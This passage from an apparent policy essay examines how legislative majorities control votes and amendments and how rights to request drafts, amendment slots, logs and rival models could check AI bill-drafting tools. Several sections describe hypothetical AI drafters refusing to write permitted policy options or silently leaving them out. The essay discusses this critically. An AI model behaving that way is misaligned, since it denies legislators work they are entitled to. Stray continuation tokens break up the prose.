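The majority can change the procedures that members use against it. In April 2025, House leaders tried to kill the proxy-voting petition by adding a provision to a special rule on other business. Some Republicans objected, and the House voted the rule down. The petition's sponsor, Anna Paulina Luna, later accepted a compromise that lets an absent member pair with a member on the other side of the vote who is present and agrees not to vote.

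Leaders had more success blocking votes on tariffs. Under the National Emergencies Act, a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution to end a national emergency, and the House must vote within three days after that. President Trump had used emergency powers to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, so Democrats could have forced votes on them without a petition. In March 2025, the House adopted a special rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for this purpose, so the 15 days could not run out.

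Later rules did the same for Trump's worldwide tariffs and kept the clock stopped until the end of January 2026. In February the House rejected another extension, by 217 to 214, after three Republicans joined the Democrats. The next day it voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. Each time, a majority had to agree to stop the clock. But a member who would vote against the tariffs could support a special rule that avoided the vote, and few voters would notice.

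Speaker Mike Johnson has called discharge petitions "too common", and Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted a higher threshold for many such motions, according to Axios. If the House required more than 218 signatures, a bare majority of members could no longer force a vote, and the leaders' negative agenda power would be much harder to overcome.

### A right to have an option drafted

Members can't discharge a bill that nobody has written. A legislature could partly address this by letting a set number of members require both a full draft of any option that an AI drafter omitted or refused to write and a vote on that draft.

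In Congress, any member can already ask the legislative counsel to draft a bill, so the new right would mainly add a deadline and a guaranteed vote. The right would be more useful in a legislature that has few lawyers and gives all its members the same AI drafter.

Suppose a state legislature has 100 members, and a committee is about to mark up a dam bill that began as an AI draft. The committee publishes the text it will start from. Any ten members, on or off the committee, can then request another option within five days. They only need to describe it in a sentence or two, such as "state employees inspect the dams, and owners pay a fee."

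A nonpartisan lawyer in the drafting office gets ten days to write the option as an amendment, and asks the ten members about anything they left open. The lawyer may use AI but is responsible for the text. The lawyer's responsibility matters most when the AI has refused to draft an option, since the same system might refuse again or write a weaker version. If the AI drafter had called the option unconstitutional, the lawyer also gives the committee a short opinion on whether it is.

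The committee may well reject state inspectors, but it can't report the bill until it has held a recorded vote on the amendment.

The threshold is ten rather than 51 because a drafting request takes little from the majority, only some of a lawyer's time and one committee vote. Requiring a majority makes sense for a discharge petition, which takes control of the floor from party leaders. A threshold of 51 would also make the right to request a draft nearly useless, since 51 members who already wanted state inspectors could usually find a way to add them.

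If this right existed only in the chamber's own rules, the majority could suspend it as easily as the House stopped the tariff clock. Colorado's GAVEL amendment, which guarantees every bill a committee vote, is safer because it is in the state constitution. But a constitution is a poor place for details about AI drafting, which may need to change every year. A legislature could put the basic right in the constitution or a statute and leave the number of days to its rules.

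### Members have to know what is missing

The design's main weakness is that members can request only options they have thought of. It therefore works better against refusals than against silent omissions.

Suppose again that the AI drafter includes state inspectors in one of every 20 drafts, and that all 100 offices ask it once for a dam bill. If the drafts are independent, at least one office will almost certainly see the option, but the chance that ten or more will see it is only about 3 percent. The right therefore works only if somebody who notices the option persuades nine others to sign.

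People outside the legislature can notice what a bill omits. State engineers who want the inspection work would see that it was missing as soon as they read the bill, and could take the idea to a member. The committee should therefore publish its starting text before the five days begin. Records of what the AI drafter refused to write would also reveal some omissions. Neither would help much with an option that has no organized supporters and that no one has tried to draft.

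### What if everyone uses it?

A low threshold could overwhelm the drafting office with requests. In a minute, a chatbot can list 50 ways to inspect dams, and a party that wants to delay the bill could request all of them with the same ten names.

One solution is to ration signatures. Suppose each of the 100 members may sign two requests a year, and each request takes a lawyer 20 hours.

| Signatures needed | Most requests in a year | Lawyers' time |
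|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4,000 hours |
| 3 | 66 | 1,320 hours |
| 10 | 20 | 400 hours |
| 51 | 3 | 60 hours |

At ten signatures, the work would take perhaps a quarter of one lawyer's year. Montana's limit on drafting requests works similarly. All requests on a bill should also share the same ten days, so that opponents can't delay the bill by filing requests one after another.

If signatures are rationed, however, a member with two may use them on options that embarrass the other party rather than on correcting a dull definition that leaves out tribal governments. Other members are least likely to notice dull omissions like this one without help. The legislature could exempt small corrections from the limit, but whoever decided what counts as small would become a gatekeeper too.

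### Choosing by lot

The British House of Commons allots some of its debating time by lottery. Each session, members who want to propose their own bills can enter a draw, and the 20 winners get first claim on the 13 Fridays reserved for such bills. The winners don't need signatures, and the government doesn't choose them.

In 2024, Kim Leadbeater came first in the draw and introduced a bill to allow assisted dying, on which the government was neutral. The Commons passed it in June 2025 by 314 to 291, though it still needed the House of Lords' approval. Most winners have less success, partly because opponents can keep talking until the time runs out. Supporters can end the debate only by winning a vote with at least 100 members on their side, and these bills are usually debated on Fridays, when many members are in their constituencies. The draw gets a bill onto the agenda without majority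 support, but the bill soon needs many active supporters.

Choosing drafting requests by lot would keep the amount of work fixed, however many requests AI helps members produce. If the 100-member legislature gave each member one entry and drew ten a year, a request with a single supporter would have a 10 percent chance of a full draft. But the draw could pick a trivial request over one with 40 supporters.

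The legislature could use both methods, reserving ten drafts a year for requests with ten signatures and another ten for winners of the draw. A member who had just heard about state inspectors from an engineer could then look for nine allies, and enter the draw if too few signed.

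## The minority's right to offer amendments

Once the dam bill is on the House floor, a member who wants state inspectors can try to add them with an amendment, which requires no petition and only one majority vote. But House members can usually offer a floor amendment only if a special rule permits it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule*. The leaders who decide which bills come up therefore also decide who may amend them.

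### One amendment can change which bills come up

A majority party, like the committee under an open rule, may hold back a whole bill because it expects to dislike the amended version. This can happen even if the minority can offer only one amendment.

Suppose again that the majority party's median member wants dam owners to pay 60 percent of inspection costs, the median legislator wants 50, and the minority party wants 30. If majority leaders bring up a bill that sets the share at 60, the minority can offer an amendment lowering it to 41, which the median legislator slightly prefers. The leaders do better to set the share at 50 in the original bill, since no amendment can beat that.

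| Owners' share under the status quo | Result if the minority can't amend | Result if the minority gets one amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 55 | 55 (no bill suits both sides) | 55 |
| 68 | 60 | 68 (leaders hold the bill back) |
| 75 | 60 | 50 |

In the first and last rows, the right to amend moves the law to the median legislator's ideal. With a status quo of 68, it leaves all three worse off. The majority party would like to cut the owners' share to 60, but it expects an amendment to bring the share down to 50, which is further from its ideal than 68 is, so it does nothing. This is one reasonable argument for limiting amendments, though it applies only to a narrow range of laws.

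### What the House allows now

In 1993 and 1994, 44 percent of special rules in the House were open and only 9 percent were closed, according to figures from the congressional scholar Don Wolfensberger, posted by the Dreier Roundtable. Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* reports that by 2025 the Rules Committee was banning all floor amendments on about 84 percent of the measures it sent to the floor, and that the last fully open rule was in 2014.

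Even when the committee accepts amendments, it now turns down most of them.

| Period | Majority party | Share of submitted amendments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2019 | Republican | About 58% |
| 2019–2023 | Democratic | About 54% |
| 2023–2025 | Republican | About 68% |
| 2025 | Republican | About 80% |

The House Rules Committee blocks the minority's amendments at the highest rate. House Rules Committee Democratic staff's *How Donald Trump Stole Congress* (2025) counted amendments since Mike Johnson became Speaker in October 2023 and found that the committee had blocked 89 percent of Democratic amendments, 64 percent of bipartisan ones and 54 percent of Republican ones. The report is partisan, but its overall figures agree with Bloomberg Government's. It also notes that the committee didn't invite amendments on 85 percent of the measures it considered in 2025, so the number of blocked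 amendments leaves out those that members didn't bother to write.

Some blocked amendments would have broken the House's rules, and leaders have reasons for blocking others. Virginia Foxx, who chairs the Rules Committee, told Bloomberg Government that a narrow majority has to be "extremely careful" about which amendments get a vote. Members who can threaten the leaders seem to get more amendments to the floor. Andy Ogles, of the hard-line House Freedom Caucus, got about 140 of some 335 amendments to the floor in 2023 and 2024, more than any other member in a single Congress in 15 years.

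A structured rule also limits what members can do with the amendments it permits. One from July 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025) let only a named member offer each amendment, fixed the order and debate time, and generally barred changes to the amendments. A member who liked state inspectors but wanted a smaller fee couldn't have proposed that compromise.

Members who can't amend a bill may look for another way to get a vote. Four Republicans signed the discharge petition on health insurance subsidies only after the Rules Committee blocked every Republican amendment on the subject, according to the House Rules Committee Democratic staff. Members can also vote down the special rule itself, which they did nine times from 2023 to 2025 after more than 20 years without a defeat. On June 30, 2026, the House voted 198 to 224 to reject another rule, which covered the annual defense bill and three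 other measures (LegiList, 2026). But the minority can defeat a rule only with help from members of the majority, who may have different objections.

### The motion to recommit

Until 2021, the House minority could offer one amendment that the Rules Committee couldn't block. Just before the final vote on a bill, a member of the minority could move to recommit it, or send it back to committee, with instructions to return it "forthwith" with a particular amendment. The bill never left the floor. If the motion passed, the committee's chair immediately reported the bill back with the amendment, and the House voted on it.

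The motion to recommit is as old as the House, but a bill's supporters once controlled it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Motion to Recommit in the House of Representatives* (2016) explains that the House allows only one proper motion per bill, so a bill's manager would often make an empty one, expecting it to fail, to block a real one from an opponent. In 1909, members who opposed Speaker Cannon's control of the House gave a bill's opponents priority in making the motion and barred the Rules Committee from preventing it. The committee could still restrict the motion's instructions until 1995, when a new Republican majority ended that power.

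Democrats removed the instructions and the ten minutes of debate from the motion to recommit when they organized the House in January 2021. Legislative Procedure's *Motions to Recommit* describes how two Republican motions had passed early in 2019 and set off a fight among Democrats over who was to blame. Some Democrats wanted to abolish the motion altogether, according to Roll Call's *House rules package offers compromise on members' requests* (2021).

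The minority can still move to send a bill back to committee, but the motion can no longer contain an alternative policy, according to *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 117th Congress (2021-2022)* (Hudiburg, 2021). The committee does not have to act on the returned bill. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Motion to Recommit* explains that Republicans responded by printing in the Congressional Record the amendments they would have offered. After they won the House in 2022, they kept the weaker motion.

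### Did the motion change any laws?

*Minority Rights and Majority Power* (Krehbiel and Meirowitz 2002) models the motion to recommit as a real limit on the majority. As in the dam example, the minority can use the last amendment to pull a bill toward the median legislator. An earlier version of the paper, *Power and Motion to Recommit*, explains that how much this helps depends on the status quo and on what the members want.

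If the minority could always move a bill to the median, we might expect it to offer the motion at every chance and to win. Ramjug (2022), in *Cross-Pressure in the U.S. House of Representatives*, a preliminary conference paper, attributes this prediction to Krehbiel and Meirowitz and compares it with later counts, including one by Jason Roberts and another by Gary Cox, Chris Den Hartog and Mathew McCubbins. Ramjug adds figures for the years when the motion was strongest.

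| Count | Years | How often the minority used the motion | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | 1909–2002 | On 31% of bills that got a final-passage vote | 10% |
| Cox, Den Hartog and McCubbins | 1953–1998 | About one motion for every eight final-passage votes | About 13% |
| Ramjug | 1995–2020 | On 51% of eligible bills | 6% |

The motion succeeded on only about 3 percent of eligible bills, by Ramjug's figures. Cox and his coauthors concluded that the minority valued the motion for some reason other than influence over policy, but didn't settle which.

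These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a motion that worked perfectly as a threat would rarely pass. In the dam example, leaders who foresee the amendment write their bill at 50, which leaves the minority with no amendment that could win. To find out whether the motion worked this way, a researcher would have to check whether leaders wrote more moderate bills when the minority had the motion than when it didn't.

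The evidence is better on what the minority wanted from the motion. Ramjug (2024), in *Procedure, Power, and Policy in the Post-Reconstruction United States House of Representatives*, argues that the minority used it mainly to embarrass vulnerable members of the majority. For instance, the minority might propose to bar anyone convicted of fraud from receiving the dam bill's grants. A majority member from a closely divided district could vote yes and annoy the party's loyal voters, or vote no and see the vote used in a campaign advertisement. Ramjug found that the minority was more likely to offer a motion when it could put these members in a difficult position without dividing its own party. Majority-party members' votes on these motions also fit this explanation, but their votes on final passage did not.

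An amendment that would embarrass the majority can still affect policy, since leaders may fix a weak provision to avoid the vote. But a minority party that chooses its one amendment to influence voters is unlikely to use it to correct a definition that leaves out tribal governments.

Ordinary amendments seem to have been more useful for changing bills than the motion to recommit. Ramjug cites a study by Roderick Kiewiet and Kevin Roust, who found that the minority's amendments passed significantly more often during the House's normal amendment stage than through the motion. The spread of closed rules may therefore have reduced the minority's influence over policy more than the 2021 change did.

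### When the majority loses an amendment

The political scientists Daniel Magleby, Nathan Monroe and Gregory Robinson have studied how majorities lose votes on amendments. Roll rates based on final passage don't count these losses. In 2009, for example, Democratic leaders needed the votes of antiabortion Democrats to pass their health insurance bill, so they let Representative Bart Stupak offer an amendment to keep federal subsidies from paying for plans that covered most abortions. Most Democrats voted against the amendment, but 64 joined the Republicans and it passed 240 to 194. The House then passed the bill 220 to 215.

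Most Democrats voted for the final bill, so a count of final-passage votes would record a success for the majority. Yet the majority had lost on an issue that many of its members cared about deeply. The leaders could have blocked the amendment, but the bill would probably have failed. The amendment's supporters got their vote because the leaders needed theirs, and a minority party that offers no votes for the bill has no such leverage. (The law that Congress enacted in 2010 used different language from the Senate.)

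Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015) model both kinds of leverage in *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking*. In the first version of the model, the majority leader writes a bill that nobody can amend, and only the leader can offer members favors for their votes. On the model's scale, with the preferences from the dam example, a leader who wants the owners' share to be 60 could raise it from 55 to almost 60, even though the median legislator wants 50.

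In the second version, the minority leader can offer one amendment but still has no favors to trade. In the third, the minority can't amend the bill but can offer favors of its own. Either change alone produces more moderate laws. Even a minority with far fewer favors to offer can restrain the majority, because its offers force the majority to offer more for every vote. If the two parties are evenly matched, though, probably nothing passes.

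These results come from a mathematical model, not voting records, and the model assumes that ordinary members have no loyalty to their party. It is still useful for thinking about the House today. In a 2013 draft, Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman noted that the first version of their model fits a closed rule best when the minority also lacks its motion to recommit. Since 2021, the minority has had only a motion to recommit that can't amend the bill, and most special rules are closed.

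### Relevance, and the Senate's amendment slots

House amendments must be relevant, or "germane," to the bill. The same test applied to the instructions in a motion to recommit. The rule stops members from attaching gun laws to a dam bill, but whether an amendment is germane depends partly on the bill's wording. An amendment on state inspectors has a good chance if the bill is about how to get private dams inspected, but it is easier to challenge if the bill only changes "two" to "five" in an existing law on owners' duties. An amendment to replace a grant with a tax credit would probably fail under either bill, because taxes belong to another committee. The Rules Committee can waive the requirement, so it constrains the minority more than it constrains the leaders.

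The Senate has no committee that writes special rules, and senators can usually offer amendments on any subject. But the Senate's precedents limit how many amendments can be pending at once, and the presiding officer calls on the majority leader first. The leader can therefore offer an amendment for every slot, even if each one only changes a date. Other senators then can't offer amendments unless a slot opens or every senator agrees. Senators call this "filling the amendment tree," and leaders of both parties have done it.

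Unlike the House minority, the Senate minority can deny the leader the 60 votes usually needed to end debate until the leader allows some of its amendments. In budget reconciliation the leader doesn't need those 60 votes, but senators can still offer amendments after the time for debate runs out, and they often vote on dozens in a row.

### Amending a draft that AI wrote

Amendment rights suit AI drafters better than they suit committee chairs in one respect. A chair who fears an amendment can keep the bill in committee, but an AI drafter can't. Once its draft is on the floor, anyone with the right to amend can correct its wording or put back an option it left out. (Party leaders can still hold back the bill if they dislike where the amendments would take it.)

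Some corrections are easy, such as adding tribal governments in one line if a chatbot defined "State" as the 50 states. Having state inspectors do the inspections instead of owners is harder, because provisions throughout the draft depend on owners doing the work. The amendment has to change who inspects, who keeps the records, who pays and what happens when someone misses an inspection. If it changes only who inspects, an owner could face a fine because a state inspector never came.

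Amendments also depend on the exact text their writers are working from. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Luna, 2026) consists of four small edits, such as removing "integration," from page 102, line 15. If leaders release a new version with different page breaks, edits like these point to the wrong words. The other option is a substitute amendment, which replaces the whole text and can take about as much work as a new bill.

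The first draft keeps some influence even if members may amend everything in it. The sponsor may have spent ten minutes with a chatbot, while a member who wants the bill to use state inspectors has to understand the draft, find every passage that conflicts with that change and persuade a majority to accept it. AI can help with this work too, and a minority office with few staff may benefit more than the majority does. But the draft also affects which amendments are relevant. If the AI wrote a narrow bill, an amendment to use state inspectors could be ruled out of order before anyone debated it.

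### What the minority would need

Suppose a state legislature guaranteed the minority party one amendment, with a recorded vote, to every bill that began as an AI draft. The right would mean little without someone to write the amendments. If the legislature took up 100 such bills a year and each amendment needed 15 hours of a lawyer's time, the minority would need 1,500 hours, or most of one lawyer's working year. A legislature could easily afford that, but it would have to set the time aside, because a drafting office that serves committees first, as the House's does, may be busiest with the majority's work just when the minority needs help.

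The lawyer also needs time to read the bill. House rules generally require a bill's text to be published 72 hours before the House considers it on the floor, although a special rule can waive this requirement. The defense bill for fiscal 2025 was 1,008 pages long when it left committee, according to Burke. Finishing it in 72 hours would require reading 14 pages an hour without sleep, and the deadline for submitting amendments can come well before the vote. A waiting period that grew with the length of the bill would make more sense now that a chatbot can lengthen a bill in seconds.

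Even with enough time, problems are hard to spot in a bill that consists mostly of instructions like "strike 'two' and insert 'five'." A comparison with existing law, like those the House's Comparative Print Suite produces, removes that difficulty. Hudiburg reports that the House once barred consideration of certain measures until it had published such a comparison in searchable form, but dropped the ban in 2021.

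A comparison with existing law still won't show that the bill could have used state inspectors. A one-page list of the bill's main choices (who inspects, who pays, which dams count and what the penalty is) would help the minority more. A reader who sees "Who inspects: the owner" is more likely to ask who else could. The drafting office should write the list, because the sponsor has little reason to draw attention to alternatives.

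### Amendments that nobody has time to read

The 338 amendments that the House accepted, out of more than 1,387 proposed, lengthened the fiscal 2025 defense bill from 1,008 pages to 1,484. Amendments can evidently change a bill a great deal even when the Rules Committee blocks most of them. But a member would have needed 46 hours to spend two minutes on each of the 1,387, so most members must rely on summaries, staff and party leaders.

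The 2026 dispute over Representative Anna Paulina Luna's amendment matters even if AI wrote only the summary. The pasted chatbot text, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reproduces, included the words "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)." A colleague might well decide how to vote based on a statement like that without knowing whether a person had checked it.

Luna first posted that her staff had used AI "to correct a draft text," according to *MAGA Congresswoman Denies Using AI to Write Bill* (Novak, 2026). She then deleted the post and wrote that AI had checked the spelling and grammar of the summary, not the amendment. Novak suspects that the first post was an admission, but "draft text" could also have meant the summary, and nobody has shown that AI wrote the amendment.

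House members can bypass the legislative counsel's office when drafting legislation, and at least one aide writes amendments with Copilot. Luna was therefore wrong to write, in another post, that no House legislation is ever drafted with AI because all of it comes from that office, which can't use AI. The claim that the office's lawyers can't use AI is closer to the truth. The Next Web reports that a designer of one of the House's drafting tools told Politico the lawyers can't use commercial AI, although some of the office's staff are testing Copilot.

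The number of amendments was already rising before chatbots. Members submitted about 2,000 to the Rules Committee in 2011 and 2012 and more than 8,600 in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Government, partly because the committee had replaced paper copies with electronic filing. AI could lead to far more amendments because it can remove most of the writing as well as the paperwork.

### Eighty-two million amendments

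In September 2015, Roberto Calderoli, a Northern League senator, used software to produce about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform that would have reduced the Italian Senate's powers. The software only had to vary the wording, which required no analysis of the reform. At one minute per amendment, day and night, the Senate would have needed about 156 years to consider them all.

The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, threw out most of the amendments together, on the ground that examining them would have blocked the chamber's work indefinitely. For the rest, the Senate could use the "kangaroo," a shortcut that disposes of a group of similar amendments with one vote. The Senate passed the reform in October, but voters rejected it in a referendum the next year.

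Calderoli's amendments failed to stop the bill, but a presiding officer who can discard millions of amendments unread can also discard a few good ones among them. A minority that floods the chamber also gives the majority an excuse to restrict everyone's right to offer amendments. AI makes such floods harder to handle than in 2015, when officials could see that Calderoli's amendments were variations on the same text. A language model could write thousands that differ in substance and each look like a serious proposal.

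A right to one amendment per bill avoids the problem, because the minority must choose one amendment even if AI drafts a million. It also takes little of the chamber's time. The House considered about 113 measures under special rules in 2025, so restoring the old motion to recommit, with its ten minutes of debate, would add about 19 hours of debate a year. The House already votes on the weaker version of the motion.

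Party leaders would choose the amendment, and would probably pick one that hurts the other side at the next election. They might choose one about state inspectors if a dam had recently failed, but they almost certainly wouldn't choose one about the tribal governments that a chatbot's definition left out.

The House handles dull corrections better by combining many uncontroversial amendments and passing them with one vote. A legislature could let each member submit two or three short corrections per bill for such a package, and let any ten members remove an item to debate it separately. A legislature of 100 members would then receive at most 300 corrections per bill, however many AI can write. A lawyer would still have to read them, since a faulty definition could pass in the package as easily as a good one.

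## Duties, records, rival drafters and bans

Petitions and amendments can't do much until somebody has written a bill. A legislature can also act on the drafting itself by setting duties for AI drafters, keeping records of what they do, getting competing drafts, or limiting when members may use AI.

### Serving both sides

A House drafting lawyer must be impartial about policy and loyal to each client, and so should write equally good bills for owner inspections and for state inspections.

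An AI system can be impartial between parties without being loyal to the legislator using it. The House's version of Copilot treats Democrats and Republicans alike when it refuses to criticize politicians, but a drafting lawyer would have to write a resolution condemning the governor if a legislator asked for one.

A legislature could test for both qualities by writing 200 pairs of drafting requests, with each pair asking for opposite policies on the same subject, and having experienced drafters grade the system's drafts. If they rate 180 of one side's drafts as good but only 160 of the other's, the system probably isn't impartial, since a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. If they rate only 100 as good on each side, the system is impartial but drafts poorly for both sides.

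### What AI companies promise

AI companies have published tests of their models' political neutrality, but not of their neutrality in drafting bills. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI grader had scored its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 94 percent even-handed on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. A month earlier, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Both companies have since released newer models.

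These results seem to conflict with the independent test IssueBench, which found models closer to Democratic voters' views on a subset of issues. The tests used different models and different kinds of prompts. Anthropic's prompts requested help with each side of an argument, whereas IssueBench included prompts that took no side. A model could write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax, yet still favor the tax when someone requests an essay about it without specifying a side. OpenAI's figure is a share of all ChatGPT responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so it is a poor guide for an office that mostly asks about policy.

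An aide who asks for a dam safety bill usually doesn't say who should inspect the dams. A chatbot might write a strong bill for state inspectors when asked for one, but otherwise leave them out. A company can promise political neutrality without promising that its chatbot will raise missing options, which a good drafting lawyer does by asking questions.

### Who would enforce the duties?

The Speaker can dismiss the head of the drafting office, and a lawyer who betrays a client can lose the right to practice, but neither penalty makes sense for a chatbot. Fourie and colleagues compare a language model to a calculator and argue that a named person must answer for each decision the model contributes to. That person could work for the company that supplies the AI or for the member who uses it.

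A legislature has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. It could then require the supplier to pass the test with paired requests, give notice before changing the model, and disclose any standing instructions about policy. But a contract covers only the systems the legislature buys. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one Republican aide put all his phone contacts and years of text messages into a personal Claude account. The House's contract with Microsoft doesn't affect what that account produces.

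The buyer also decides what neutrality means. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. Supporters of those policies would be unlikely to call that neutral. If a legislature's majority put similar terms in the contract for a shared AI drafter, the minority would have good reason to distrust the drafter.

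Lawsuits are a weaker remedy. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) announced a California law, AB 316, that bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused harm on its own. The plaintiff still has to prove the harm. A representative whose dam bill left out state inspectors has lost a chance to consider them, and it's hard to see what a court could award for that.

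The duty may therefore work best if it falls on the member's own staff. Representative Norma Torres, who sits on the committee that oversees House operations, said that responsibility for a bill "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot", according to The Next Web. An office could require one aide to sign each AI draft, confirming that they had checked its definitions and asked for at least two other ways to achieve the sponsor's aim. A busy aide might sign without doing either, but the signature would still identify who was responsible for the checks.

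### Keeping a log

An AI drafter can easily record the aide's requests, its own standing instructions, the model version, every draft and every refusal. An auditor could use this log to find that the drafter left state inspectors out of every draft because of its instruction against new spending.

The log would also show which compromises the representative was willing to accept. Members expect their lawyers to keep this secret. If they thought the other party might read the log, they would stop asking candid questions or move to a private account, and the log would miss the conversations that matter most. A legislature could reduce this problem by giving different people access to different parts of it.

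| Part of the log | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and model versions | The public |
| Number of refusals, by subject and party | The public, as totals for several months |
| Requests, drafts and individual refusals | The member's own office |
| A sample of full records without names | A nonpartisan auditor with the same duty of confidentiality as the drafting lawyers |

The totals have to cover enough requests that readers can't trace them to individual members. If the legislature published the totals weekly and only one member was working on dams, a single refusal on that subject would reveal what that member was doing.

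Silent omissions are harder to log than refusals, because an option that never came up leaves nothing to record. If the legislature required the AI drafter to list the alternatives it considered, the model could write a plausible list afterward, whether or not those alternatives affected the draft. The list might give the aide useful ideas, but it would be poor evidence of how the draft came about. An auditor would learn more by repeating the aide's request many times while the company still offers that version of the model.

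Congress's public records of its own AI use don't go nearly this far. In 2023, the Committee on House Administration began requiring several House offices and agencies to disclose what they use AI for. Its December 2024 report lists the Smithsonian's work on bird calls, but sums up congressional offices' uses as "Varied Member, Committee, and Leadership Use Cases". The committee also realized that suppliers were adding AI to software the House already used, so staff could use AI without opening a chatbot. It turned to the House's purchasing process to track AI, but purchasing records can't show what an aide asked a system for or what the system left out.

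### Checking a draft against existing law

The House's Comparative Print Suite shows what a bill would change in existing law, but keeps no record of how the bill was written. It grew out of a rule the House adopted in 2017. One part of the rule calls for a document showing a bill's changes to current law, and another calls for a comparison between versions of a bill (Gullickson, 2018).

Suppose section 3(b) of an existing law requires an owner to inspect a dam two times every ten years, and a bill amends section 3(b) by striking "two" and inserting "five". The software reads the instruction, finds "two" in the cited section of a stored copy of the law and makes the change. The aide then sees the whole sentence with "two" crossed out and "five" added.

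If an AI drafter mistakenly cites section 3(d), which doesn't contain the word "two", the software returns an error. But if the draft cites section 3(c), which makes owners keep records for two years, the software changes "two" to "five" and reports no error. The aide has to notice that owners would now keep records for five years and that the number of inspections hasn't changed.

The suite took years to develop. Roll Call (2019) reported that an early version was "about 90 percent there" and that the drafting office's staff had to check its results. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020) quotes a committee lawyer who spent about 45 minutes preparing a comparison by hand and then got one from the software in 10 seconds. By the end of 2024, an advanced edition also let staff upload their own drafts, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2024).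 The Office of the Clerk has since been moving the suite's data from a supplier's systems to its own, which should make the House less dependent on that supplier.

A comparison can omit a relevant provision that the bill doesn't amend. If section 2 of the law defines a dam as a barrier at least 25 feet high, and the bill doesn't change that section, the aide may not see that the new rule exempts shorter dams. A state engineer might know to check the definition, but the suite is on an internal site for Congress. A legislature that wanted outsiders to catch such problems would have to publish the comparison, preferably with the definitions that apply to the changed sections.

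### Getting a second draft

The easiest way to get a competing draft is to give the same request to models from different suppliers. Many aides could do this today, because both chambers allow Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the House also allows Claude. But two products can use the same model. Microsoft has built much of Copilot on OpenAI's models, so an aide who compares Copilot with ChatGPT may learn less than one who compares either with Claude.

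The House's drafting lawyers have less choice. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson, of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, asked Congress in March 2026 for $650,000 to let eight support offices test AI tools, including $50,000 for the House's drafting office. The money would let the offices compare at least two systems, so that they don't commit to one supplier too early. Wilson also said that the House often takes more than a year to authorize new technology. By then, a second model may be several versions out of date.

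The majority and minority could also have separate systems, which would keep the majority's settings from shaping the minority's drafts. The Republican Study Committee already has its own system, the Byrd Bot. If Democrats built a rival, they would have no reason to tell Republicans about a provision that the Byrd Bot had wrongly discarded. Each party corrects mistakes when it gains from doing so, and neither may gain from adding tribal governments to a definition that left them out.

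A person could also work on the same request without seeing the AI's draft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI drafter omits 30 percent of the options its user would have wanted to consider, and that a lawyer working alone would think of 60 percent of the omitted options. Together they would miss 12 percent of the options. If the lawyer reads the AI's polished draft first and thinks of only 30 percent of the omitted options, they would miss 21 percent.

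Before opening the AI's draft, the lawyer could spend an hour listing the main choices and the alternatives for each, instead of writing a second bill. For 100 bills a year, the lists would take 100 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for full drafts if each took 20. The list won't help if the sponsor ignores it. A lawyer who has worked on dam bills for years may also leave out the same unusual ideas as a model trained on those bills, such as making insurers do the inspections.

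### What the House permits

The House's AI policy defines permitted and prohibited uses, and requires a comprehensive review at least once a year. Staff may not use AI to finalize legislation, make personnel decisions or create deepfakes, and may not put constituents' information into a chatbot. The penalties in theory range from losing access to AI tools to prison, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but enforcement depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves. Wilson said staff at every training session were unsure what they were allowed to do.

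Even an aide who knows the rule on finalizing legislation may find it hard to apply. If a chatbot writes the entire dam bill and the aide corrects one comma, a person has arguably finalized the text. The rule would be more effective if it required a person to make or approve the bill's main choices.

Individual offices can set stricter rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training and may not use AI for "final products" such as speeches, and the office makes unannounced spot checks. These checks might catch an aide who pasted in a speech written by a chatbot, but they probably wouldn't reveal that a bill drafted by a chatbot had left out state inspectors.

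The House is stricter with its drafting lawyers, who can't use commercial AI, than with its members. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, called this a "complete incongruency", according to The Next Web. Some difference is arguably reasonable, because a member who puts a secret plan into a chatbot risks only that member's secrets, while the drafting office holds both parties' plans. But the restriction makes it harder for a lawyer who receives a faulty AI draft to check it with another model. A secure system that kept each client's work separate would remove much of the reason for the restriction.

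Such a system would still make mistakes. The acting Librarian of Congress told the House in March 2026 that the Congressional Research Service couldn't accept a single invented fact or bad citation, even while asking for $5.4 million for an AI platform. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard. A better test for drafting is whether lawyers who use AI make fewer mistakes, and miss fewer options, than lawyers who don't.

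Parliaments elsewhere can consult the IPU's 2024 guidelines on AI, which call for human oversight and transparency. The guidelines are only advisory, and a parliament still has to decide what a human must check before a bill moves forward.

### Disclosing AI's role

A legislature could let members use AI but make them disclose it. If every bill on which staff used AI needed a label, nearly all bills might soon carry one, and readers would learn nothing from it. Fourie and colleagues recommend fuller disclosure as AI's role moves from wording to substance. They follow their own advice by stating that a language model helped them gather sources, wrote the first draft of a table and helped with final editing.

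For the dam bill, a disclosure that a chatbot chose to make owners do the inspections, and that the sponsor considered no alternatives, would help a committee see which provision to question. A disclosure that AI corrected the spelling would matter little. Few sponsors would volunteer that they had considered no alternatives, and some wouldn't know that the chatbot had made a choice. A committee might get a more honest answer by asking every sponsor which alternatives they had considered, whether or not they used AI.

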